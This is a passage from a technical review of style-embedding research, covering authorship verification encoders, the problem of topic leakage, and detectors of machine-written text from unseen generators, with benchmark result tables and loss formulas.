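The encoder trained on Reddit transferred best, scoring more than 80% as high as encoders trained on the test domain itself. Encoders trained on other domains transferred poorly to Reddit, and the one trained on fan fiction did worse than TF-IDF on Amazon reviews.

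The researchers credit Reddit's size and its variety of subjects. TF-IDF identifies Reddit authors much less often than authors in the other datasets, which suggests that Reddit authors repeat their subjects less. Size clearly matters too, since training on only 100,000 Reddit authors lowered the score on fan fiction to 36.7, almost the same as for the encoder trained on 100,000 Amazon authors. But enlarging the Amazon set to 250,000 and then 500,000 authors improved the score by only about 1% each time. The added authors had written fewer reviews each, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding authors.

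Mixing sources could also hurt performance. Adding fan fiction to the Reddit training data cut the Amazon score from 68.9 to 53.5. This may be partly because half of each batch then came from fan fiction, so an encoder could reject about half of the negatives by genre alone. With the same two sources, *Layered Insights* (2025) raised the Amazon score to 69.4 by using vectors from every transformer layer instead of only the last.

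### When the subject gives the author away

People return to the same subjects, so an encoder can often identify an author by topic. Wegmann and colleagues measured this topic leakage with Reddit posts. They kept the anchors and positives fixed and took the negatives from anywhere in the dataset, from the same subreddit (a forum on one subject) or from the same conversation. They trained the same type of encoder on each kind of negative and tested each one on all three kinds. The table gives the AUC.

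| Negatives in training | Tested on random negatives | Tested on same subreddit | Tested on same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa as it is) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Training with random negatives raised the AUC by 0.18 on the easy test but by only 0.05 on the hard test, where both authors were in the same conversation. Most of the gain on the easy test apparently came from learning topic rather than style. Training with negatives from the same conversation instead lowered the AUC by 0.08 on the easy test and raised it by 0.11 on the hard one. These encoders were trained with losses on single pairs or triplets rather than InfoNCE. The two losses gave nearly the same results, so the differences in AUC came from the choice of negatives.

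### The STEL-or-Content test

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a more direct test. An older one, STEL, gives an encoder two anchor sentences in different styles and two test sentences to match with them. The anchors are paraphrases of each other, as are the test sentences, so content can't help. STEL-or-Content makes content misleading. Suppose the anchor is "r u still going 2 the museum", and the encoder must choose between these sentences:

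- "lemme know when ur train gets in"
- "Are you still planning to visit the museum?"

The first option is correct because it matches the anchor's style. In the toy model it scores w and the paraphrase scores 1 − w, so an encoder passes only if it gives style more weight than content. An encoder with w = 0.4 would fail every time, although it captures a good deal of style and could do well on STEL.

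All three encoders scored below the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa scored 5%, an encoder trained on triplets with random negatives scored 24%, and one trained on triplets with negatives from the same conversation scored 42%. Nearly all of the last encoder's success came from telling formal from informal sentences (69%) and simple from complex ones (24%). It scored only 4% on contractions and 3% on digits used as letters.

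When the researchers clustered this encoder's embeddings, one cluster consisted mostly of posts with curly apostrophes, which were almost absent elsewhere. The shape of an apostrophe doesn't depend on topic, but it may depend on the writer's phone or software. An encoder that relies on it could fail when the writer changes devices.

### Harder positives and harder negatives

*Separating Style from Substance* (Fincke and Boschee, 2024) changed how both positive and negative pairs are selected. For positives, its system, SADIRI, uses the two documents by each author that differ most in meaning, as measured by Sentence-BERT, and drops the author if the cosine similarity between them is above 0.2. For negatives, it groups authors into batches in which one document by each author is similar to documents by others, as measured by the encoder's embeddings from the previous round of training.

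The training data came from eight sources, including Reddit, news, books and product reviews, and no author appeared in more than one source. The test data covers board-game reviews, citizen journalism, instructions and two kinds of forum. The table shows how often at least one of the first eight results was by the right author.

| Training pairs | Same genre | Different genres |
|---|---|---|
| Random positives and negatives | 57.0 | 22.5 |
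| Hard positives only | 56.1 | 28.9 |
| Hard negatives only | 71.3 | 31.1 |
| Both | 66.4 | 36.7 |

Both changes helped across genres, and their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains. This fits the toy model, which requires w to be above zero for either change alone and above one half for the two together. Hard positives lowered the score within a genre, where a shared subject is often a valid clue to authorship. They also cut the number of training authors from about 413,000 to 202,000, so the lower score may partly reflect less data. Hard positives still helped across genres despite this cut.

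In the same experiment, broader training data helped only when the negatives prevented the encoder from separating authors by source or subject. Expanding the data from Reddit alone to all eight sources raised the cross-genre score from 34.1 to 36.7 with hard negatives, but lowered it from 31.9 to 28.9 with random batches.

### One content in two styles

Pairs of real posts never control content completely. In one of Wegmann and colleagues' triplets, the anchor and the positive both praise the same Spider-Man game, so the encoder could match them by the game rather than by style. For *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the training texts instead. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions or emojis. In each pair, one text has the feature and the other has less of it or none.

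An anchor might be "The committee rejected the plan", with "My sister painted the fence" as the positive. The negative could be "The plan was rejected by the committee". The loss for a triplet is

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

where f gives the embeddings of the anchor a, positive p and negative n. It reaches zero once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by 0.1. In half of the triplets the negative paraphrases the anchor, and in the other half it paraphrases the positive. The main version of StyleDistance also learns from Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit triplets, which make up half of its data.

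On a STEL-or-Content test with five style features, Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit-trained encoder averaged 22%, StyleDistance 29%, and a version of StyleDistance trained only on synthetic text 31%. But the 40 features in the synthetic training data include the five in the test. When Patel and colleagues removed those five, the score fell to 22%, and removing related features as well lowered it to 18%. RoBERTa scored 5%, so about half of the gain over RoBERTa carried over to unfamiliar kinds of style, but the lead over Wegmann and colleagues' encoder did not.

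### Masking content words and adding languages

A more obvious remedy is to mask the words that carry the topic. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes POSNoise, which replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels but keeps function words and punctuation. The study applied POSNoise only to non-neural methods because it might disrupt the features that neural encoders had learned.

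Other results support that caution. When Fincke and Boschee masked content words in a similar way, their baseline's score fell from 57.0 to 45.9 within genres and from 22.5 to 19.9 across genres. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (Kim, Zhang and Jurgens, 2025) compares several kinds of masking on English text. The table shows how often the correct author appeared in the top eight results.

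| Masking during training | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| Everything except common function words | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Proper nouns | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| Random content words | 24.7 | 16.2 |

These scores don't show how much of an author's style lies in content words, because the encoders were trained on masked text but tested on unmasked text. Random masking avoids much of this mismatch, since the encoder still receives most content words, including those an author favours, but can't depend on any one of them. In the LUAR experiments, randomly masking words of all kinds also raised the Amazon-to-Reddit transfer score slightly, from 23.7 to at most 26.4.

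Kim and colleagues' full model, MSR, was trained with random masking on texts by 4.5 million authors in 36 languages. Compared with an encoder trained only on English, it scored 3.0 points higher on new English domains and 9.2 points higher in languages absent from training. Kim and colleagues fill each batch mainly from one language, because most negatives in a mixed batch are in a different language and so too easy to tell apart. This step seems essential, since without it the gain on new English domains would have been only about 0.8 points. The non-English texts also came from Wikipedia pages such as discussions between editors, so the gains may come partly from new genres, not only new languages.

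A later benchmark, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), casts some doubt on MSR's advantage in other languages. It compared 40 models on tests that include six European languages besides English. On those six, StyleDistance, trained only on English, averaged 58.4 and MSR 48.9. However, on some of the same data, MSR came first when every encoder read only the start of a long document, but not when each embedded the document in pieces and averaged the results.

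### Topic as a shortcut and as evidence

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) compare the main encoders in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*. Verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, and the scores are AUC times 100. CISR is Wegmann and colleagues' encoder, and LUSR is a newer encoder that needs no author labels.

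| Encoder | Verification | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 78 | 82 | 5 |
| MSR | 73 | 82 | 6 |
| CISR | 70 | 78 | 24 |
| StyleDistance | 73 | 85 | 30 |
| LUSR | 74 | 84 | 25 |

LUAR is best at recognising authors and worst at preferring style to content. Its STEL score shows that it records style, so its embeddings apparently contain both style and content, with content weighing more. CISR's score of 24 is lower than the 42 in the original paper mainly because the newer table weights each kind of style equally, while the original average weights every test item equally and includes far more items on formality and complexity.

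LUAR's use of topic can help or hurt, depending on which authors it has to tell apart. In Wegmann and colleagues' training data, both posts came from the same subreddit in 56% of same-author pairs, compared with about 1% of random pairs by different authors. Sharing a subreddit therefore multiplies the odds that two posts have the same author by about 50. This is useful evidence for an investigator searching all of Reddit, but it doesn't help distinguish candidates who all post in that subreddit. Among those candidates, the link between topic and authorship is weaker than it was in training, so an encoder that learned the stronger link will be too confident that texts on the same subject share an author.

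The *STEB* results show this change. An encoder can use topic to solve the easy tests but not the hard ones. The table's first two columns give AUC times 100, and the last gives a retrieval score that is higher when the right author ranks nearer the top. The LUAR row is for a version trained on Reddit.

| Encoder | Easy verification | Hard verification | Finding an author's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
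| LUAR | 86.6 | 61.2 | 77.6 |
| MSR | 88.9 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 62.2 | 49.6 |

MSR falls from first to last, and CISR rises from third to first. STEL-or-Content scores predict this change only roughly, since StyleDistance leads LUAR by 25 points on that benchmark but by only one on hard verification. Even a score of 65.6 is not far above chance. Removing topic information therefore makes an encoder somewhat more reliable when topic is misleading, but much worse at searches where topic helps.

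Content can also be good evidence of authorship within a single conversation. Wegmann and colleagues give the example that a post mentioning "my husband" and another mentioning "my wife" probably come from different people. A choice of words can reflect both style and content, and Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, call separating the two a possibly insurmountable problem.

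The pretrained models already contained much of the information about style. In the same retrieval test, the large version of RoBERTa scored 61.1 without any training on authorship, higher than CISR or StyleDistance. The large E5 encoder scored 49.9 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder scored 35.2, which suggests that training on pairs of texts with similar meanings can weaken the evidence of authorship in a model's representations. LUAR started as an encoder of meaning but scored 77.6 after training on pairs of texts by the same author, which shows that such training can strengthen that evidence.

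### Recent results across genres

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, compared three models on German forum posts, reviews and stories from one fan-fiction site: a classifier using more than 4,000 hand-built features, the MSR encoder, and Gemma-4-31B, a large language model they fine-tuned to judge whether two texts shared an author. They kept MSR's embeddings fixed and used the new data only to adjust its threshold for calling two texts a match.

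Gemma scored highest on all seven test sets, but its scores depended heavily on its training data. Its F1 score on reviews was 0.89 (1 is perfect) after training on reviews, and about 0.2 lower after training on stories or forum posts. Training on a mixture of all genres worked best for every comparison between genres. With the training data cut to 3,640 pairs and every text set to 500 words, MSR came first on reviews and stories, though not by a significant margin. A fixed encoder such as MSR therefore seems most useful where labelled pairs are scarce.

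They also tested English news articles and tweets. MSR reached 0.88 on pairs of articles and 0.84 on pairs of tweets, but only 0.69 when one text was an article and the other a tweet. Gemma reached 0.87 on the mixed pairs. Part of MSR's drop may come from its threshold rather than its embeddings, because the threshold was based on pairs of articles, and texts in different genres tend to look less alike whoever wrote them. Another approach, which compares embeddings from the Mistral-7B encoder described earlier, had reached 0.80.

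*AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with about 21,000 queries, also found that different models perform best at verification and retrieval, and that even the best scores are far from perfect. Verification needs one threshold that works for every pair, while retrieval only needs to rank the candidates for each query correctly.

Transfer is difficult partly because an author doesn't have a single style. When Kiefer and colleagues plotted authors using hand-built features, the points grouped mainly by genre, even though the same people had written in several genres. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) therefore represents each author as a distribution over document embeddings instead of one point.

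Style also changes with age and habit. The best model in the German study scored 0.90 on reviews written within a year of each other, but 0.69 on reviews written nine to ten years apart. The drop on forum posts was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.68. The models were trained and tested on one genre, so changing genre can't explain the decline. Encoders trained to match posts that an author wrote close together may also do worse on texts written years apart. LUAR's training encourages such matches by sampling consecutive comments within each collection.

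## Recognising machine-written text from unseen generators

A detector of machine-written text estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Developers usually train it on human text and output from a few known generators. Its accuracy tends to fall on text from a generator released later, because it may have learned patterns specific to the generators in its training data.

Some researchers have tried to detect text from unseen generators by adding a contrastive term to the detector's training objective. Others use an encoder that learned writing style from human authors to compare new texts with a few samples from the generator in question.

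### The benchmarks and a strict metric

MAGE, a benchmark from 2023, contains human text from ten domains and machine text from 27 generators in seven families, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and Meta's LLaMA. To test detectors on unseen generators, it leaves one family at a time out of the training data, and another test does the same with domains. M4 covers eight generators and nine languages, and its sources include Wikipedia, Reddit and the arXiv collection of scientific papers. RAID is much larger, with over six million texts from 11 generators in eight domains.

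Most of these generators are small or old. In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) count only two or three commercial models in each benchmark. They built a newer benchmark, MIRAGE, from 17 generators, 13 of them commercial. Detectors that had scored above 0.9 on earlier benchmarks did much worse on MIRAGE, so a high score on MAGE, M4 or RAID is weak evidence that a detector will work on newer generators.

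A detector gives each text a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The usual summary of its performance is AUROC (the same measure as AUC in the authorship tests), which covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody could use. For example, at a threshold with a false-positive rate of 10%, a school would wrongly accuse 100 of every 1,000 students who wrote their own essays.

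Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, therefore count only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They plot the share of machine texts caught against the false-positive rate, take the area A under that part of the curve, and rescale it. With p as the highest false-positive rate allowed, here 0.01, the usual rescaling is

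score = 50 · [1 + (A − p²/2) / (p − p²/2)]

Guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. A detector that catches an average of 92% of machine-written texts over this range scores 96, while one that catches only about a fifth scores 60.

### ConDA: a contrastive term and unlabelled text

*ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a developer has labelled articles for an old generator and an unlabelled mixture of human and machine articles for a new one. The new generator is therefore unseen only in that its output is unlabelled.

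Their training program starts from RoBERTa and makes a second version of every article by replacing some words with synonyms. A classifier learns to label both versions of the old generator's articles as human or machine. A small added network reduces each embedding to 300 numbers, and a contrastive loss treats the two versions of an article as a positive pair. These pairs need no labels, so the program can make them from the unlabelled articles too.

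A final term, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the distance between the old and new collections. It compares their average embeddings after a mapping that lets the average reflect more of each distribution's shape. The whole loss is

L = (1 − λ₁)/2 · (K + K′) + λ₁/2 · (C_old + C_new) + λ₂ · MMD

Here K and K′ are the classification losses on the original and altered articles, C_old and C_new are the contrastive losses, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights.

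Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested every pairing of six generators of news articles, with one as the old generator and another as the new. RoBERTa trained only on the old generator reached an average F1 score of 59.4 out of 100 on the new one, and ConDA reached 78.8. The gains varied widely. ConDA raised the score from 22 to 99 when the news model GROVER was the old generator and CTRL the new, but it lowered the score by four or five points in three of the 30 pairings.

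They also removed parts of the loss. The table gives F1 scores for three of the new generators, averaged over the five possible old generators.

| Training | CTRL | FAIR's translation model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator only | 57.2 | 41.2 | 74.4 |
| ConDA without the contrastive losses | 62.6 | 44.2 | 85.4 |
| ConDA without MMD | 69.8 | 39.8 | 65.0 |
| Full ConDA | 84.6 | 54.8 | 86.6 |

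Adding the contrastive losses to the rest of ConDA raised the score by 22.0, 10.6 and 1.2 points. The losses were much less useful without MMD. Compared with training on the old generator alone, the version without MMD did better for CTRL, slightly worse for the translation model and 9.4 points worse for GPT-2.

The choice of pairs may explain this. Replacing a few words with synonyms doesn't change who or what wrote an article, so the contrastive loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore the generator. The program also computes this loss separately for the old and new collections, so the loss doesn't bring them together, but MMD does. The contrastive losses may help by keeping individual articles distinct while MMD merges the collections.

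Part of the gain also comes from where the threshold falls. For CTRL, the contrastive losses raised F1 by 22 points, but they raised AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, only from 0.898 to 0.944. For the translation model, AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.812, so the ranking of the articles clearly improved as well.

The best old generator to train on is hard to predict. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues treated ChatGPT as the new generator, AUROC ranged from 0.626 to 0.877 depending on which old generator supplied the labelled text. They tested only news and leave to later work the case where no text from the new generator is available, even unlabelled.

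### DeTeCtive: each generator as an author

In *DeTeCtive*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat each generator as an author with its own style. They train with supervision, using labels for the model that wrote each text and for that model's family.

Take a text by LLaMA-13B. One contrastive loss uses other texts by LLaMA-13B as positives and everything else as negatives. A second uses texts by other LLaMA models as positives and texts from outside the family as negatives. A third uses machine text from other families as positives and human text as negatives. For a human text, the positives are other human texts and the negatives are all machine texts. Each loss has the form

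ℓ = −log [ exp(m/τ) / (exp(m/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

where m is the anchor's average similarity to all its positives, sⱼ is its similarity to negative j and τ is the temperature. Guo and colleagues add an ordinary classification loss for human against machine.

The program classifies a new text by comparing its embedding with stored embeddings of the training texts and using the labels of the nearest ones. A developer can therefore add labelled samples from a new generator or domain to the store without retraining the encoder.

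Guo and colleagues used MAGE to compare DeTeCtive with a supervised classifier built on Longformer, a transformer for long texts. They measured average recall, which is the mean of a detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts.

| Test | Longformer classifier | DeTeCtive | DeTeCtive with new samples stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen generators | 86.6 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Unseen domains | 68.4 | 82.6 | 89.6 |

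The extra samples helped much more with new domains than with new generators. Guo and colleagues suggest that the encoder already recognises a new generator by its resemblance to familiar ones.

It is harder to tell how much the contrastive losses contribute, because the ablations cover only familiar generators and domains. The full method scored 96.2 there. With a single contrastive loss separating human from machine text, it scored 94.2, so the labels for models and families added about two points. Removing the classification loss lowered the score to 95.0. Using the trained classifier's output instead of nearest neighbours lowered it to 93.2, a larger drop than any change to the losses caused.

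None of these versions removes the contrastive losses altogether. The nearest comparison is with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, which scored 87.3, about six points below DeTeCtive's own classifier. But the losses may not account for the whole gap, because DeTeCtive started from a RoBERTa model with SimCSE training, and Guo and colleagues ran the other detectors on their default settings.

Their tests of starting models also show that contrastive training can weaken the evidence a detector needs. Before any training on detection, RoBERTa's embeddings gave an average recall of 77.9, but those of its SimCSE version gave only 66.4. For BERT, the figures were 77.4 and 68.2. After DeTeCtive training, the SimCSE version of RoBERTa did slightly better than the original, with 96.2 against 95.0. Training on pairs with similar meanings had apparently made the evidence less prominent but still usable.

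*FAID* (2025) extends the approach to texts that a person and a language model wrote together, which DeTeCtive has to label as either human-written or machine-written.

### Success on one new benchmark and failure on another

Both papers tested their detectors on data that differed from the training data mainly in its generator or domain. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, instead trained on RAID and tested on other benchmarks. Their detector uses the pretrained model DeBERTa and an InfoNCE loss in which human and machine labels determine the pairs. They compared it with a BERT classifier also trained on RAID and with Binoculars, which needs no training on labelled text and measures how predictable the words are to a language model. CHEAT contains 35,304 academic abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT.

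| Test data | Detector | Accuracy | Machine texts caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Contrastive | 95.98% | 94% | 0.9% |
| RAID | BERT | 95.31% | 98.9% | 11.8% |
| RAID | Binoculars | 82.81% | 79.7% | 10.9% |
| CHEAT | Contrastive | 97.83% | 98% | 2.0% |
| CHEAT | BERT | 76.75% | 99.2% | 45.7% |
| CHEAT | Binoculars | 97.41% | 99.5% | 4.7% |
| M4 | Contrastive | 50.83% | 4% | 1.8% |
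| M4 | BERT | 66.42% | 58.7% | 25.8% |
| M4 | Binoculars | 71.35% | 44.5% | 1.8% |

On CHEAT, the contrastive detector kept its accuracy, while BERT flagged nearly half of the human abstracts as machine-written. On M4, the contrastive detector labelled almost everything human. BERT was more accurate there, but it wrongly flagged a quarter of the human writers, so it would not be much use to a school. Binoculars is a more informative comparison because it had the same false-positive rate as the contrastive detector, 1.8%, and detected eleven times as many machine texts.

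Sandhan and colleagues attribute the difference to style. RAID contains arXiv abstracts, which resemble those in CHEAT. Texts in M4 are longer, with more digits and a wider range of characters. They also describe a shift from formal sources such as news and Wikipedia to informal ones such as Reddit.

Informality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. RAID also has Reddit posts, and Khan and Andrews (2026) use them in the experiments in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*. M4 also includes Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers. Unless the M4 test left these out, a detector that caught only 4% of the machine text must have missed nearly all of the formal machine text. Separate scores for each source would settle this, and a test on texts cut to equal length would show whether length matters.

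The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the two trained detectors start from different pretrained models. Sandhan and colleagues didn't train DeBERTa with an ordinary classification loss, so either the loss or the model could have caused the success on CHEAT or the failure on M4. A badly placed threshold could also explain some of the failure.

The detector compares a text with the average embedding of human text and the average embedding of machine text. In one of their experiments, recalculating the machine average from about 25 samples of a new generator's text, without changing the encoder, substantially improved detection of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

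### Style embeddings and a few examples

In 2024, Rivera Soto and colleagues detected machine-written text with an encoder that was not trained on any. They retrained LUAR, an encoder that matches texts by the same author, on comments by five million Reddit users. An instructor who suspects that a certain language model wrote a text can prompt the model for a few samples, each about as long as a social-media post. The encoder turns the samples into one vector, and the detection score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the text's embedding.

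Style embeddings can recognise machine-written text if a language model's style stays fairly constant across prompts and differs from the styles of people. To make the test difficult, Rivera Soto and colleagues asked Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write Amazon reviews in the style of a given human review. The embeddings still separated the generators from people and from one another. Features that distinguish human authors evidently also help to recognise machines.

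A June 2026 comparison in the paper that introduced LUSR tested this kind of detection on M4 with Amazon reviews added. The scores use the metric limited to 1% false positives. The last column shows scores on a harder task, in which the detector gets five samples from each of several generators and must recognise text from any of them.

| Encoder | Training | One sample | Five samples | Several generators, five samples each |
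|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Reddit authors | 60 | 87 | 82 |
| LUAR, more domains | Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange authors | 60 | 89 | 83 |
| LUAR, with machine text | Reddit authors, then older generators too | 61 | 88 | 82 |
| CISR | Reddit authors, with topic controlled | 58 | 84 | 81 |
| ProtoNet | Older generators and human posts | 61 | 87 | 64 |
| SBERT | Sentences with similar meanings | 52 | 62 | 57 |
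| LUSR | Reconstruction from paraphrases | 69 | 96 | 93 |

With five samples, LUAR detected roughly three quarters of the machine-written texts, while SBERT, which encodes meaning, detected about a quarter. LUAR starts from a Sentence-BERT model, so its later training on pairs of texts by the same author probably accounts for most of the difference.

Including machine text in training raised LUAR's score by one point or less. ProtoNet, a RoBERTa model trained to classify text from the older generators GPT-2 and OPT, did as well as LUAR at recognising a single generator. With several generators, ProtoNet's score dropped to 64, while LUAR's fell by only five or six points. An encoder may be better prepared for many different styles if it has learned to tell apart millions of people rather than a handful of generators.

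A single sample is rarely enough. Binoculars, which uses no samples, scored 69 on the same data, compared with 60 for LUAR. An investigator who can't obtain several texts from the suspected generator would do better with Binoculars.

Style embeddings also leave out useful evidence. Khan and Andrews combined LUAR with word predictability and simple counts such as the number of sentences. They used 32 human and 32 machine texts from each domain and kept GPT-4o out of the training data. On RAID, where many of the test texts had been altered after generation, style alone scored 68.5, predictability 77.3 and the counts 66.3, while all three together scored 88.4.

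### LUSR: learning style from what a paraphrase removes

LUSR came first in the comparison on M4, although its encoder was not trained contrastively. In the 2026 paper, Rivera Soto and colleagues define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. For example, a language model might reword "kettle died after 2 wks lol" as "The kettle stopped working after two weeks." The paraphrase keeps the meaning but removes the lower case, the digit, the abbreviation and the "lol". An encoder that helps to restore the original must record such features.

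The training program gives a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, three inputs: the paraphrase, an embedding of the original's meaning, and an embedding of the original from the LUSR encoder. The language model has to reproduce the original word by word, and the loss is

−Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, paraphrase, meaning, style)

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the original. The encoder of meaning is a Sentence-BERT model whose weights stay fixed. The paraphrase and this embedding already supply the content, so the LUSR encoder can lower the loss mainly by recording what they lack. Training uses no negatives.

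When Rivera Soto and colleagues let the encoder of meaning change during training, the score with five samples fell from 96 to 91, presumably because that encoder began to capture some of the style itself. The choice of paraphrasing model mattered less. Replacing Mistral-7B with two other models in turn gave scores of 96 and 93.

LUSR's objective suits detection unusually well because it trains the encoder to describe how a machine's version of a text differs from the human one, a difference LUAR never trains on. LUSR's seven-point lead over the best version of LUAR may not come from the objective alone, though, because LUSR also starts from the large version of RoBERTa, while LUAR starts from a smaller model. LUSR isn't entirely independent of author labels either, since the researchers used them to choose a varied training set of about a million posts by 63,184 people, although the loss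 doesn't use them.

### New generators and new domains

For cases where no samples of the new generator exist, Rivera Soto and colleagues fitted a detector to LUSR's embeddings using MAGE's training data. It relies on the idea that machine text varies less in style than human text. The program computes the average embedding c of the machine texts once, and training then pulls machine texts towards that point by minimizing

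(1/N) Σᵢ ‖φ(f(xᵢ)) − c‖²

Here f is the LUSR encoder, φ is a small added network and the xᵢ are the N machine texts. The detector classifies a text far from c as human. The network could make this loss zero by mapping every text to c, including human texts. An equally weighted InfoNCE loss, with machine texts as positives and human texts as negatives, prevents this. The finished detector therefore depends on contrastive training, although the original encoder doesn't.

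On MAGE's ordinary test set, the detector scored 78 on the strict metric, against 81 for the Longformer classifier. Using nearest neighbours on LUSR's unmodified embeddings gave 73, compared with 65 for LUAR, so most of the detector's performance was already present before fitting. The paper's ablations concern how the encoder learns style and don't measure how much the InfoNCE term adds.

Which of the two detectors scored higher then depended on what was new in the test data. These scores are full AUROC times 100, so they don't show which detector would catch more machine-written text at a false-positive rate of 1%.

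| Test | Longformer classifier | LUSR detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen generators | 93 | 97 |
| Unseen domains | 95 | 91 |

Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that style depends less on the particular generator than the cues a classifier picks up do. Style also varies by domain, which fits the results on domains. A person writes differently in a news report than in a forum post, so an encoder that records style has to handle changes unrelated to whether a machine wrote the text.

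Longformer scored 95 on unseen domains, while Guo and colleagues reported an average recall of 68.4 for the same kind of classifier on the same test. Both results can hold if the classifier still ranks most machine texts above human ones in a new domain but its threshold is wrong for that domain. In Shi and colleagues' terms, this would be mostly classifier bias rather than lost information. DeTeCtive's 14-point lead on unseen domains might then come more from a better decision rule than from better embeddings. This explanation would also account for why storing samples from the new domain helped so much.

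Ignoring the domain altogether may be the wrong goal. In *DEER*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a detector trained on a mixture of domains missed some texts that a detector trained on a single domain caught, even in domains new to both. Their detector, which isn't contrastive, combines small specialised networks, each trained on one domain, with small shared networks trained on all of them. Another network learns which to rely on for each text. On five unseen MAGE domains, F1 averaged 79.9 for plain RoBERTa, 83.5 with only the shared networks, 83.8 with only the specialised ones and 85.7 with both.

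### Separating the generator's habits from signs of machine writing

In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to isolate what all generators have in common. Their detector starts from BERT and splits its embedding into two branches, one for telling human from machine text and one for identifying the generator. At test time, the detector uses only the first branch to classify text.

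Three additions keep the information in the two branches separate. First, each branch outputs a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed vector, and a penalty grows as that distribution moves away from a shared default. This acts as an information bottleneck because it discourages a branch from recording anything that doesn't help with its own task. Second, training perturbs each branch with statistics from the other branch's output for a different text, and the classifier must still answer correctly. Finally, training changes each branch so that the other branch's classifier fails on it, which removes information that would identify the generator from the first branch.

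Pu and colleagues trained on six of MAGE's seven families and tested on the one left out. PECOLA is an earlier detector that combines contrastive learning with selective changes to the text.

| Family left out | BERT | PECOLA (contrastive) | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
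| GLM | 92.4% | 78.3% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 83.9% | 97.2% |

PECOLA beat BERT by 1.4 to 4.2 points on the four families that BERT found hardest, but lost by 8.8 to 14.1 points on the other three. On average, PECOLA scored 80.6%, BERT 84.3% and the separated branches 88.1%. Although PECOLA differs from BERT in more than the loss, its results make it hard to argue that a contrastive term reliably helps with new generators.

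Pu and colleagues measured each addition by building up the detector in stages.

| Version | FLAN-T5 left out | OPT left out |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.9% | 82.1% |
| With two branches | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| With the bottleneck | 65.2% | 87.1% |
| With disturbance between branches | 66.8% | 88.3% |
| With the last training stage | 68.9% | 89.1% |

Splitting the embedding achieved little by itself. The bottleneck made the largest difference in both tests, at 3.2 and 3.4 points, so limiting what the branches could record mattered more than giving them separate tasks. These figures may depend on the order of the additions, since each was made to an already improved detector.

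The same team also varied the number of families in the training data while keeping its size at 12,000 texts.

| Detector | OPT left out, two families | OPT left out, five families | FLAN-T5 left out, two families | FLAN-T5 left out, five families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.8% | 78.1% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| PECOLA | 70.1% | 81.1% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Separated branches | 73.1% | 83.2% | 54.7% | 64.5% |

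When trained on two families, the separated branches beat BERT by only 0.3 points on OPT, and PECOLA did worse than BERT. With five, both beat BERT. Two families are hardly enough for a method to learn what generators have in common. In both tests, plain BERT trained on five families was more accurate than every detector trained on two or three. Pu and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data matters more than its volume, but they held the volume fixed in this experiment, so it supports only the claim that variety matters.

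## Changes to training that aim at robustness

More varied training text helped in many of the experiments described so far, but developers can't always get it. Several teams have instead changed the pairs, the loss or the network's weights. Some of these changes require text from the new domain, while others use only the existing training data.

### Training on the documents to be searched

A search engine needs its documents before it can answer any queries, so developers nearly always have unlabelled text from the new domain. In *COCO-DR*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) used such text to adapt a retriever whose labelled queries all came from MS MARCO. They first measured how much the BEIR datasets resemble MS MARCO. On a scale where 100% means identical distributions, the average similarity was 34.6% for document words and 32.4% for query types. Dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO fell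 furthest behind BM25 on the least similar datasets.

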